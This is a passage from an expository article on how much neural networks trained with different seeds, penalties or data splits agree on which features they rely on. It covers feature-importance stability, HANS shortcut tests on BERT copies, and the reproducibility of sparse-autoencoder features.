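We can instead write each weight as a square, $w_i = a_i^2$, and train $a_1$ and $a_2$. This is a simple two-layer network that multiplies each input by $a_i$ twice. The gradient for $a_i$ is proportional to $a_i$, so every step multiplies $a_1$ and $a_2$ by the same factor. This time the *ratio* of the weights stays constant, at 4 to 1, and training ends at (0.8, 0.2). Both models start with the same function and fit the data perfectly, but in the two-layer network a negligible initial difference gives the first copy four times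 the weight of the second.

Some differences between solutions don't change which features a network relies on. Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights moves the network to a different point in weight space, but it still computes exactly the same function. A layer of 100 units has 100! such arrangements. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) suggests that, apart from these symmetries, the good solutions may lie in essentially one connected basin. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reports that the neurons in a layer often compute nearly the same set of internal features in independent runs, but in a different order.

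However, two networks in the same basin can rely on different input features. In the two-copy example, the loss is zero everywhere on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but reliance shifts completely from one feature to the other along it. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained networks that differed only in their initial weights and connected pairs of them with curves of nearly constant loss. On an artificial dataset with two features, whose classes form interlocking crescents, the networks performed similarly on test data, but at some points their input gradients had very different directions.

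### Why do networks often agree anyway?

If the loss alone determined what networks learn, they would differ far more than they do. One reason they don't is that they are biased towards simple functions, which pushes them towards the same features. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that this bias exists even before training. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a common explanation is that simple solutions occupy much more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find one.

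*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Every network relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference to the predictions. Larger networks, regularisation and adversarial training didn't change this. The 2026 paper isolates the strongest components of what networks learn and finds that networks do pick up information from the photographs. A network can therefore contain information about a feature that has little influence on its output.

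Networks can also rely on features because they are easy to learn. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which nonlinear networks, especially deeper ones, relied more on easily available features than on more predictive ones. A theoretical analysis found this bias in networks with ReLU activations but not in linear models. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a misleading feature is easier to learn when its numerical scale is larger.

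When features are redundant, their scale can affect how much a model relies on each one, even if the model is linear. Suppose the second copy of a feature is three times the first, $x_2 = 3x_1$, the target is $x_1$, and both weights start near zero. The second weight then grows three times as fast as the first, and training ends with weights close to (0.1, 0.3). The second copy accounts for about 90% of the output whatever the seed, but the runs agree only because of the units used to record the data.

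How simple a feature is and how well it predicts can pull in opposite directions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that networks balance the two like someone trying to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a model $p$ is

$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label because the model's predictions are imperfect.

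Suppose a model that uses colour takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.5 bits more than necessary to encode each label, while a model that uses shape takes 1,100 bits and uses 0.1 bits more than necessary. The colour model gives the shorter total description until there are 2,500 examples, after which the shape model does. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits that contained three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a small watermark from a set of random patterns. As the amount of data grew, networks switched from one clue to another in the order the theory predicted.

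The theory describes a learner that always finds the model needing the fewest bits, so it doesn't directly predict differences between seeds, but it does indicate where they are likely. With 100 examples, the colour model in the example above needs 960 fewer bits, and most runs should learn it. Near 2,500 examples, the two models need almost the same number of bits, so small random differences could determine which one a run learns. The same applies at any dataset size to features that are equally simple and equally predictive, such as the two copies.

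More training data also doesn't necessarily lead networks to features that will work on other data. Watermarks are hard to learn because a network has to memorise many patterns, but with enough examples it can learn to rely on them, even if they are useless in images from another source.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) shows how training data can affect whether language models trained from different random seeds learn the same rule. The experiment trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. Two rules fitted all the training questions: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the second gives the correct question.

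The networks also had to copy some statements unchanged. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, such as "who doesn't sing", the networks from all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule. When all of them had one, the networks strongly favoured the correct rule. The copying task included no examples of how to form a question, but it seems to have made sentence structure useful to learn.

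When the training data mixed both kinds of statement, networks trained with different random seeds behaved differently, although all of them were still 100% accurate on ordinary test questions. On questions that distinguish the rules, the networks that had settled on a rule scored close to either 0% or 100%. Others never settled, and their scores on these questions kept rising and falling during training while their ordinary accuracy stayed constant. The rule such a network appears to follow can depend on when training stops.

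## Does high accuracy mean that networks rely on the same features?

High accuracy limits how much two networks' outputs can differ, but only on inputs like those in the test set. If each network is right on 95% of the test inputs, they can give different answers on at most 10%, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. Whether high accuracy also limits which features they use depends on how strongly the features are correlated.

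In the linear example from the last section, suppose two models have mean squared errors within 0.01 of the lowest possible. If the features are independent, the models can differ by a shift of at most 0.14 in weight from one feature to the other. If the features have a correlation of 0.98, the shift can be as large as 1, so one model can have weights of (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). Higher accuracy leaves less room for such shifts, so it should make rankings more stable. But with the correlated features, the errors would have to be within 0.0002 of the lowest possible to limit the shift to 0.14. Real datasets contain both kinds of feature, so it takes experiments to find out how much accuracy helps.

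### Accuracy and stability on tabular data

Earlier work had suggested that more accurate models give more stable importance rankings. Gan and colleagues tested this on 13 classification and 13 regression datasets, with 7 to 13,244 features each. They compared 14 ways of scoring features. Six come with the model itself, such as the size of a linear model's weights. They applied others, including Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, to a small neural network with two hidden layers. Permutation importance and Shapley values work with any model, so they applied those to several models.

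They split each dataset at random 100 times, each time training on 70% of the rows and then ranking the features. They measured agreement between the rankings in three ways, and the main results use the average overlap of the top ten features. Any two training sets share about 70% of their rows, so a new split changes the data less than a fresh sample would.

Feature rankings were often unstable. On average, random forests gave the most stable rankings, whether features were scored by the forests' built-in importance or by permutation, while Shapley values and the neural-network methods gave the least stable. However, the networks had little training, with only two passes through the data for classification, so longer training might have given different results.

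Gan and colleagues also conclude that importance rankings are less stable than predictions, but their scores for the two are hard to compare directly. They score predictions as $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the classes that different runs assign to an example. A model that guessed between two classes at random would score 0.5, while random rankings of 100 features have an average overlap of only 0.055 in the top ten.

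Two linear models, a linear SVM and a logistic regression, gave the same prediction for about 92% of test examples, but the average overlap between their top ten features was 0.34. Gan and colleagues ranked both models' features by the size of their weights, so this difference comes from the models and not from the attribution method.

To test whether accuracy is linked to stability, they first compared methods within each dataset. The more accurate methods were generally no more stable. After correcting for multiple tests, they found a significant link in only two classification datasets and two regression datasets. In one of these four, which has 4,088 gene measurements for 71 samples, the link was significant because the neural networks had almost no accuracy and almost no stability.

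Across datasets, no method's stability was significantly associated with its accuracy after correction. Stable predictions didn't guarantee stable feature rankings either, although in classification more accurate models usually gave more stable predictions.

These tests could easily miss a real link between a model's accuracy and the stability of its rankings. The main results within each dataset cover 13 combinations of model and importance method, but only six kinds of model. Four of the combinations use the same kind of neural network, so they have the same accuracy, and any difference in their stability must come from the importance method. Such differences make the link harder to detect. Using one importance method for all six kinds of model would be a cleaner test.

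The comparison across datasets has little statistical power. With 13 datasets and a correction for 13 tests, a correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, the test would detect it only about one time in ten. In the regression tasks, every method's fitted line sloped upwards, which is at least compatible with a modest link. (The 13 slopes all come from the same datasets, so they aren't 13 independent pieces of evidence.)

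Chance agreement also varies greatly between the datasets. For random rankings, the average overlap of the top ten is 0.42 with 13 features and 0.0004 with 13,244. On the wine data, which has 13 features, most methods had a stability of around 0.9, although the predictions were only moderately accurate. Some of that stability comes from the small number of features.

So accuracy is a poor guide to which method will give stable rankings, but these results don't show that accuracy has no effect. They compare different kinds of model, so they provide little evidence about whether accuracy matters among networks trained in the same way. Apicella and colleagues' image networks provide better evidence on that question. A stricter accuracy tolerance hardly made their attributions more alike.

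The choice of importance method can greatly affect the result. On the DNase data, a genetic dataset with more features than examples, permutation importance on random forests had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. The low-scoring methods included the forests' built-in importance, so neither the kind of model nor its accuracy can explain the gap.

Shuffling one of thousands of features rarely changes a forest's predictions, so many features could have a permutation importance of exactly zero. If fewer than ten features score above zero and the software breaks ties by column order, that order could account for much of the overlap.

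### Do equally accurate models form separate groups?

An average agreement of 0.5 could mean that every pair of models agrees moderately. It could also mean that the models form two equal groups, with perfect agreement inside each group and none between them. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, uses a procedure called EvoXplain to tell such cases apart:

1. Train many models on the same task and average each model's attributions over the same set of inputs.
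2. Scale the resulting vectors to length one, so that only the relative importance and signs of the features matter.
3. Divide the vectors into two to eight groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres.
4. Keep the division with the best silhouette score, which is high when models are much closer to their own group than to the next one. If no division scores at least 0.15, treat the models as one group.
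5. Measure how far the vectors point the same way by the length of their average, which is 1 if they are identical and close to zero if they have no common direction.

The main experiment used logistic regression, not neural networks. The models classified tissue as tumour or normal from the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail made 100 random splits of the patients and trained 100 models on each, varying only the strength of a penalty on large weights. Each combination of penalty and training set has only one best solution, so differences between models trained on the same split come entirely from the penalty.

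Average accuracy was 98.4%, and models with a strong penalty were only 0.21 percentage points more accurate than those with a weak one. In every split, k-means clustered the LIME attributions into two groups, one for strong penalties and one for weak ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 within the strong-penalty group, 0.88 within the weak-penalty group, and 0.83 between them. The gene HMGCS2 was in the strong-penalty group's top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits and never in the weak-penalty group's. The gene CCK was in the strong-penalty group's top 50 in 2 splits and in the weak-penalty group's in 87.

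The clustering is not good evidence that there are two distinct ways to recognise a tumour. When Bensmail shuffled the labels, so that there was nothing real to learn, k-means still found two groups on average. With SHAP attributions of the real models, the number of groups varied from two to six between splits.

The explanations also change gradually as the penalty changes. Bensmail placed each model on a scale from the explanations at the strongest penalty to those at the weakest. The middle 80% of the change was spread over a 1,000-fold range of penalties with LIME and about a 200-fold range with SHAP. A sudden switch would have covered about a tenfold range. Bensmail therefore describes a continuous path, with different genes identified at its two ends, and makes no claim about the number of groups.

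Redundant features can produce such a path. Suppose the best linear model has weights of 1, 0 and 0.4 on features A, B and C, where A and B have a correlation of 0.9 and C is independent of both. All three have variance 1. Adding a penalty of $\alpha$ times the sum of squared weights gives the following solutions:

| Penalty $\alpha$ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
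| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

As the penalty grows, some of the weight on feature A shifts to feature B, and B moves above C in the ranking. The outputs of the models with the smallest and largest penalties still have a correlation of 0.98, so these models would assign most examples to the same class. The ranking changes even though there is no second mechanism, and k-means could split the models into two groups even though they change gradually.

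With a very strong penalty, a feature's weight becomes proportional to its covariance with the target, whatever the other features contribute. The gene results fit this. Of the twelve genes most typical of strong penalties, ten differed between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction at a majority of the 30 collection sites that Bensmail checked, compared with five of the twelve most typical of weak penalties. This makes redundancy a plausible cause of the path but doesn't rule out other causes.

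Bensmail also trained deep neural networks on the same data, 100 for each split, changing only the random seed. The networks formed a single group in every split when compared using LIME. With SHAP, a second group of only two to seven networks appeared in 79 of the 100 splits. The attributions of the networks in this second group pointed largely in the opposite direction from the rest, but their average accuracy was nearly the same (98.6% against 98.7%).

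These reversals may not reflect any difference in how the networks classify patients. Each network computes a score for each class, and the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Suppose one network gives the two classes scores of $-x$ and $x$ for an input $x$, and another gives them $-3x$ and $-x$. The difference is $2x$ in both, so the probabilities are identical. But a larger $x$ raises the second class's score in the first network and lowers it in the other.

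Bensmail's SHAP values explain the score for one class, so they can reverse in this way. The LIME values showed no reversed group, and they explain the probability, which is the same in two such networks. Applying SHAP to the difference between the classes' scores would remove the ambiguity.

In another experiment, Bensmail reconstructed a published method for predicting whether a tumour will resist radiation. The data contain 22,835 gene measurements for 915 tumours. Over 20 random samples of the patients, two models typically shared only about nine of their top 50 genes. The patients used to compute the explanations did not cause this disagreement. The Jaccard similarity of the top 50 genes was 0.89 when Bensmail explained one model on two separate sets of 40 patients, but 0.11 when Bensmail explained two models on the same 40 patients.

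| Models | What varied | Mean cosine similarity (SHAP) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tumour or normal | Strength of the penalty | 0.94 | Gradual change |
| Neural networks, tumour or normal | Seed | 0.86 | One main group, a few reversed |
| Boosted trees, tumour or normal | Seed | 0.98 | One tight group |
| Radiation-resistance models | Sample of patients | 0.02 | No common direction |

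The last row is weaker evidence about equally accurate models, because some of its models may have been more accurate than others. One measure of their accuracy, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, ranged from 0.745 to 0.883. Chance could account for most of that range, since each model was tested on 183 patients.

Even a gradual change can affect which genes researchers choose to study. Bensmail simulated researchers who train models with ten penalty strengths, average the explanations and follow up the top ten genes. The simulation compared two sets of penalties, one centred on strong values and the other on weak ones. The two shortlists had 6.8 genes in common on average, but only 2.4 after the researchers set aside 25 genes that rank high under any penalty. Average accuracy differed by 0.06 percentage points, so the researchers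 could not have noticed the difference in shortlists from the test results.

Averaging can also produce a list that describes none of the accurate models. In one simulation, 50 researchers measured the accuracy of every model they trained. When the penalties covered both ends of the path, 43 of them reported a combination of strong-penalty and weak-penalty genes that was more complete than in any single model.

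### Changing a cue and watching the output

All these comparisons depend on an attribution method. A behavioural test avoids this by changing a cue in the input and recording how the network responds. If two networks respond differently, they compute different functions, and the difference cannot come from the choice of baseline or background sample.

The standard example is the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, which were about equally accurate on ordinary sentence pairs but not on pairs that swap subject and object. These test sentences come from HANS, a dataset built around three shortcuts for judging whether one sentence implies another. A network might answer yes whenever

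- the first sentence contains all the words of the second;
- the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first;
- the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first.

For each shortcut, HANS includes sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "the doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it.

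This gives six categories, and the networks performed consistently on five of them. The exception was pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Accuracy on these ranged from 5% to 55%, and on one type of sentence it ranged from 4% to 76%. The seed therefore mainly affected how the networks handled cases where a shortcut conflicts with the grammar of the sentence.

The correct answer on these pairs is always "no", so a network can score higher by predicting "no" more often, without understanding any grammar. But the networks also averaged at least 83% on every type of pair where the shortcuts work, and there the correct answer is always "yes". Indiscriminately predicting "no" therefore can't explain the results in general. A score of 55% still doesn't show that a network understands grammar reliably, since guessing would give 50%.

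On ordinary sentences, the networks had similar overall accuracy and also gave mostly the same answers. Two networks that are each about 84% accurate could disagree on up to 32% of the pairs, but these disagreed on only 6.9% on average. All 100 networks were right on 66% of the pairs and wrong on another 5%. Someone who compared their predictions one by one would have had little reason to suspect that some of them ignored word order.

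*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) points out that the scores divide the networks into essentially the same two groups as the low-loss paths between their weights, so the scores don't just reflect the choice of test sentences.

Earlier experiments on artificial tasks had similar results. McCoy and colleagues describe one from 2018 in which 50 networks learned to replace symbols in a sequence. All had above 99% accuracy on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on one set of unusual sequences ranged from nearly zero to over 90%. In another experiment, some types of network learned the same rule in almost every run, while others varied between two rules that fitted the training data equally well. The architecture can therefore affect how much the seed matters.

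D'Amour and colleagues called this general problem "underspecification" in 2020. In Bensmail's summary, the training procedure allows many equally accurate solutions and picks one arbitrarily. If an ordinary test set can't distinguish the solutions, a larger test set of the same kind won't help much. The developer needs different information, such as test cases in which a shortcut fails.

BERT is old and small by current standards, and Yang and Park's more recent experiments with pretraining seeds also used small transformers. These studies don't show how much today's largest language models would vary if developers repeated their training.

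A behavioural test also covers only the cues that somebody thought to change. Two networks could both score 60% on the subject–object swaps and still rely on different words in other sentences.

### When are differences between runs harmless?

Jordan (2023) makes a good argument that much of the variation between runs doesn't matter. Jordan's paper, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, first released as *Calibrated Chaos*, distinguishes a network's score on one test set from its accuracy on the population that the test set represents. Networks can differ in their test-set scores while hardly differing in population accuracy.

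Suppose every network classifies 80% of all inputs correctly and has an even chance of being right on each of the others. Every network then has a true accuracy of 90%. A test set of 1,000 inputs contains about 200 uncertain inputs, so test scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The network with the highest score was lucky on those 200 inputs and should do no better than the others on new ones.

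If the two sources of variation are independent,

$$\sigma^2_{\text{test}} = \sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{luck}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the variation in true accuracy and $\sigma_{\text{luck}}$ comes from the particular examples in the test set. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases and estimated these quantities.

| Model | Standard deviation of test scores | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy | Share of variance from true accuracy |
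|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

For BERT-Base, the differences in scores between seeds were mostly due to chance. The 15% of seeds with the best validation scores did only 0.09 percentage points better than average on the test set, so training many copies and keeping the best would gain almost nothing. For BERT-Large, however, most of the variation in scores came from real differences in accuracy.

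The same reasoning applies to the 100 networks that McCoy and colleagues tested on ordinary sentences. The networks' scores covered a range of 1.2 percentage points. If all the networks had the same true accuracy and disagreed with each other as often as they did, luck alone would produce a range of about 0.9 points on a test set of that size. A developer who chose the network with the highest score on these sentences would mostly be choosing at random, and could easily pick one that ignores word order.

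These were copies of BERT-Base, the model whose variation looked harmless in Jordan's experiment. The two results don't conflict, even apart from the difference in task. Jordan's result concerns average accuracy on new examples from the same source as the test set. The HANS sentences come from another source and were chosen so that a common shortcut fails. Scores on the subject–object swaps range from 0% to 66.2%, which luck can't explain. How much a difference between runs matters therefore depends on where people will use the network.

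Equal average accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a particular person will get the same decision from every network. In the example with 90% accuracy, any two networks give different answers on 10% of inputs, and for one input in five the answer depends entirely on the seed. If the inputs are loan applications, the bank can expect the same number of mistakes from every network, but the mistakes will affect different applicants.

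Two networks can make all the same predictions while relying on different features. In the two-copy example, the models are equally accurate on data from the original source, although they can rely on different copies.

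## Do the same internal features reappear after retraining?

Attributions and behavioural tests compare networks from the outside, but researchers can also check whether two runs develop the same internal features, such as a direction in the activations that responds to reflexive pronouns. They can retrain the network and look for the old features in the new one, or they can keep the network fixed and retrain only the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that extracts features from its activations. If two SAEs find different features in the same network, the difference comes from the SAEs, just as a change between two KernelSHAP runs on one network comes from KernelSHAP. Most of the recent measurements are of retrained SAEs.

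### Retraining the network

The oldest approach is to match single neurons by running both networks on the same inputs and looking for pairs, one neuron from each network, whose activations are strongly correlated. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) did this for image networks trained from different initial weights. Some neurons had close counterparts in the other networks and others had none, although groups of neurons could cover similar subspaces even when the single neurons didn't match. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained with five different random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across the models.

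A low count of matching neurons doesn't show that the networks hold different information. Suppose a layer's activations are $h$ and the next layer computes $Wh$. For any rotation $R$,

$$(WR^\top)(Rh) = Wh,$$

so a second network can hold the rotated activations $Rh$, adjust its next layer to match, and compute exactly the same thing. For example, one network might have a neuron $a$ for plural words and a neuron $b$ for the past tense. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the neurons hold $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt2$. If $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated and vary equally, no neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other, but adding and subtracting the new neurons recovers $a$ and $b$ perfectly. With 512 neurons and a random rotation, a typical correlation would be about 0.04.

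This explanation fits some parts of a network better than others. A layer that applies ReLU to each neuron separately can't be rotated freely, because its output depends on the value of each individual neuron. The residual stream of a transformer, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to, is much less tied to particular axes.

Comparing when features are active, rather than their directions, avoids the problem of rotation. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 11,000 features (8%) had a partner in the other model with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The shared features included features for trade tariffs, half-angle identities in trigonometry, and species of milkvetch.

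This is a harder test than retraining, because the two models come from different developers. The 8% could also be too low, because an SAE can miss a feature the network contains. A cleaner experiment would be to train one network with several seeds, train several SAEs on each copy, and check whether features match less often between SAEs from different copies than between SAEs from the same copy.

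The answer also depends on how similarity is measured. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues of the claim that neural networks converge on similar representations. After calibration, most of the convergence in global similarity disappeared, but the same examples were still close neighbours across networks.

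### Matching the features of two SAEs

An SAE takes an activation vector $h$ from a network and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the network's activation space and represents one internal feature, so the SAE describes $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

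To compare two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds, researchers usually

1. scale every decoder column to length one;
2. compute the cosine similarity between each direction in one dictionary and each direction in the other;
3. pair the directions one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible;
4. count the pairs with a cosine above 0.7.

Here is a small example with three features in each SAE:

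| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The best one-to-one pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.85. Only A1–B1 is above 0.7, so one feature in three matches. If we instead paired each feature in A with its nearest neighbour in B, A1 and A2 would both be paired with B1, and two in three would match. The choice of rule seems to matter little in real SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two rules gave almost the same set of matched features.

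Random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so a match at 0.7 or above is very unlikely to be chance. The match is still loose, because it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, and two directions that each match a third can be perpendicular to each other.

This method works only if both SAEs are trained on the same network. Lim and colleagues applied a random rotation to one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles between its directions. After the rotation, none of those directions matched the other dictionary at a threshold of 0.7. Two networks that differ only by a rotation would therefore appear to share no internal features.

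Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3 8B with two different seeds shared only about 30% of their features, according to Lim and colleagues' summary. Agreement can be much higher with a tiny dictionary. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained an SAE with only 15 features on sentences from a model's written reasoning. Over five seeds, an average of 93.3% of the features matched, or 14 out of 15.

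### Which SAE features come back?

A single percentage for two SAEs doesn't tell us which features are reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and $k=64$, on layer 7 of GPT-2. All of them got the same data in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. For feature $i$ of one SAE, with direction $e_i$, the estimated reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match:

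$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Bigl[\max_j \cos\bigl(e_i, e_j^{(s)}\bigr) \ge 0.7\Bigr].$$

The average was about 0.75, but most features were close to one extreme or the other. About 52% were stable (they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10% were unstable (at most 5%).

To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set some features from one group or the other to zero and measured how much worse the SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations. They also put these reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next word. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), so the researchers removed four times as many to compensate. Removing stable features still did much more damage on both measures.

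Stable and unstable features also seem to represent different things. A language model wrote a short description of what activates each feature. The descriptions of unstable features were typically about spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, while those of stable features were more often about phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

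As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of these features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score well. So a convincing description is weak evidence that an SAE feature is reproducible.

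### Different directions, same subspace

An unstable feature may disappear because the next SAE describes the same part of the activation space with different directions. Suppose one SAE has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

$$\tfrac13(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac13(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac13(2, -1, 2).$$

The two SAEs' feature directions span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between a direction from one SAE and a direction from the other is 0.667, so no features match. Counting matches would make the SAEs look as if they had nothing in common, although they differ only in their choice of axes.

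Gerasimov and colleagues found three signs that this happens in GPT-2. First, the unstable features filled 59–65% of the available dimensions, as measured by effective rank, while an equally large set of stable features filled about 80%. Second, the main directions of the unstable features from one seed captured unstable features from other seeds almost as well as those from the same seed. Finally, a classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on another.

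The subspace is large, with 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions (59–65%). A random subspace of $r$ dimensions would capture about $r/768$ of the variance of arbitrary directions, so agreement between seeds is most informative when $r$ is small.

A simulation showed that sharing a subspace is enough to make features unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in almost every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a language model has the same cause, and the simulation doesn't prove it.

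### Does a larger dictionary make features less stable?

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of three sizes on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and repeated each run with one new seed. In a separate comparison, they changed the number of active features, $k$, to 128.

| Dictionary size | Original $k$ | Matched with new seed | Matched with $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) | 389 (76.0%) |
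| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,949 (72.0%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 16,466 (50.3%) |

As the SAE dictionary grows, the number of matched features rises from 470 to 17,856, but the percentage falls because the number of unmatched features rises faster.

Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which a network's activations are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently good SAE recovers the atoms that occur most often in its training data, and that a larger SAE recovers more of them. Consistent with this, they found that 72.6% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAE had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text also shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

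The theory doesn't establish that size alone causes the drop to 54.5%, because $k$ also doubled at the largest size. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that doubling $k$ from 32 to 64 lowered the stable share from 62% to 52%. All three SAEs also trained for the same number of steps, which may have been too few for the largest one to learn its rarer features.

Enlarging a dictionary can make it more or less stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the size from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M, another small language model.

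### Averages can hide turnover

Two SAEs can have almost the same average quality and still recover different features. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) showed this in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* using artificial data with 384 known features. They trained SAEs with three seeds and counted a true feature as recovered if its highest cosine with any direction in the dictionary was at least 0.927.

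| Seed | Average best cosine | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9017 | 25.0% |
| 1 | 0.9067 | 33.1% |
| 2 | 0.9013 | 21.9% |

The averages differ by at most 0.0054. But for any two seeds, 35–39% of the features were recovered with one seed and not the other. Overall, 55% of the features were recovered with only one or two of the three seeds.

That is close to what we would expect by chance. If each SAE recovered a random selection of features, in the proportions shown in the table, 36–42% of features would change status between two seeds. At this threshold, knowing which features one SAE recovered is of very little help in predicting which ones the next will recover.

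The strict threshold partly explains the turnover. It lies just above the average cosine, so a small shift in direction often changes whether a feature counts as recovered. At a threshold of 0.8, every SAE recovered at least 97% of the features, so at most 5% could change status between two seeds. All 384 features also occurred equally often, so the data didn't favor any of them. Turnover may be lower in language models, since some of their features are much more common than others.

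### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues tested whether measurements from a single SAE could predict which features are stable. They trained SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. They then trained a classifier on six statistics for each feature. The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would give 0.5.

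| Statistic | AUROC on its own |
|---|---|
| Crowding (average cosine with the ten nearest directions in the same SAE) | 0.816 |
| Contribution to reconstruction | 0.802 |
| Average strength when active | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder direction | 0.614 |
| How often the feature is active | 0.610 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 |
| All six together | 0.869 |

Features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave an SAE more freedom to choose different directions. They suggest that such regions may represent important concepts that every SAE devotes many features to.

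Features in crowded regions have more chances of coming close to something in the other SAE, but two checks suggest that this doesn't explain their closer matches. Replacing the other SAE with a randomly rotated copy meant that crowding no longer predicted which features had the closest matches. Matched features were also active on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90, while a feature's second-best match was hardly correlated with it.

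The AUROC probably makes the task look easier than it would be in practice, because it excludes ambiguous features, those with a match in only one of the two other SAEs. Every SAE also received its data in the same order, which may make features easier to match.

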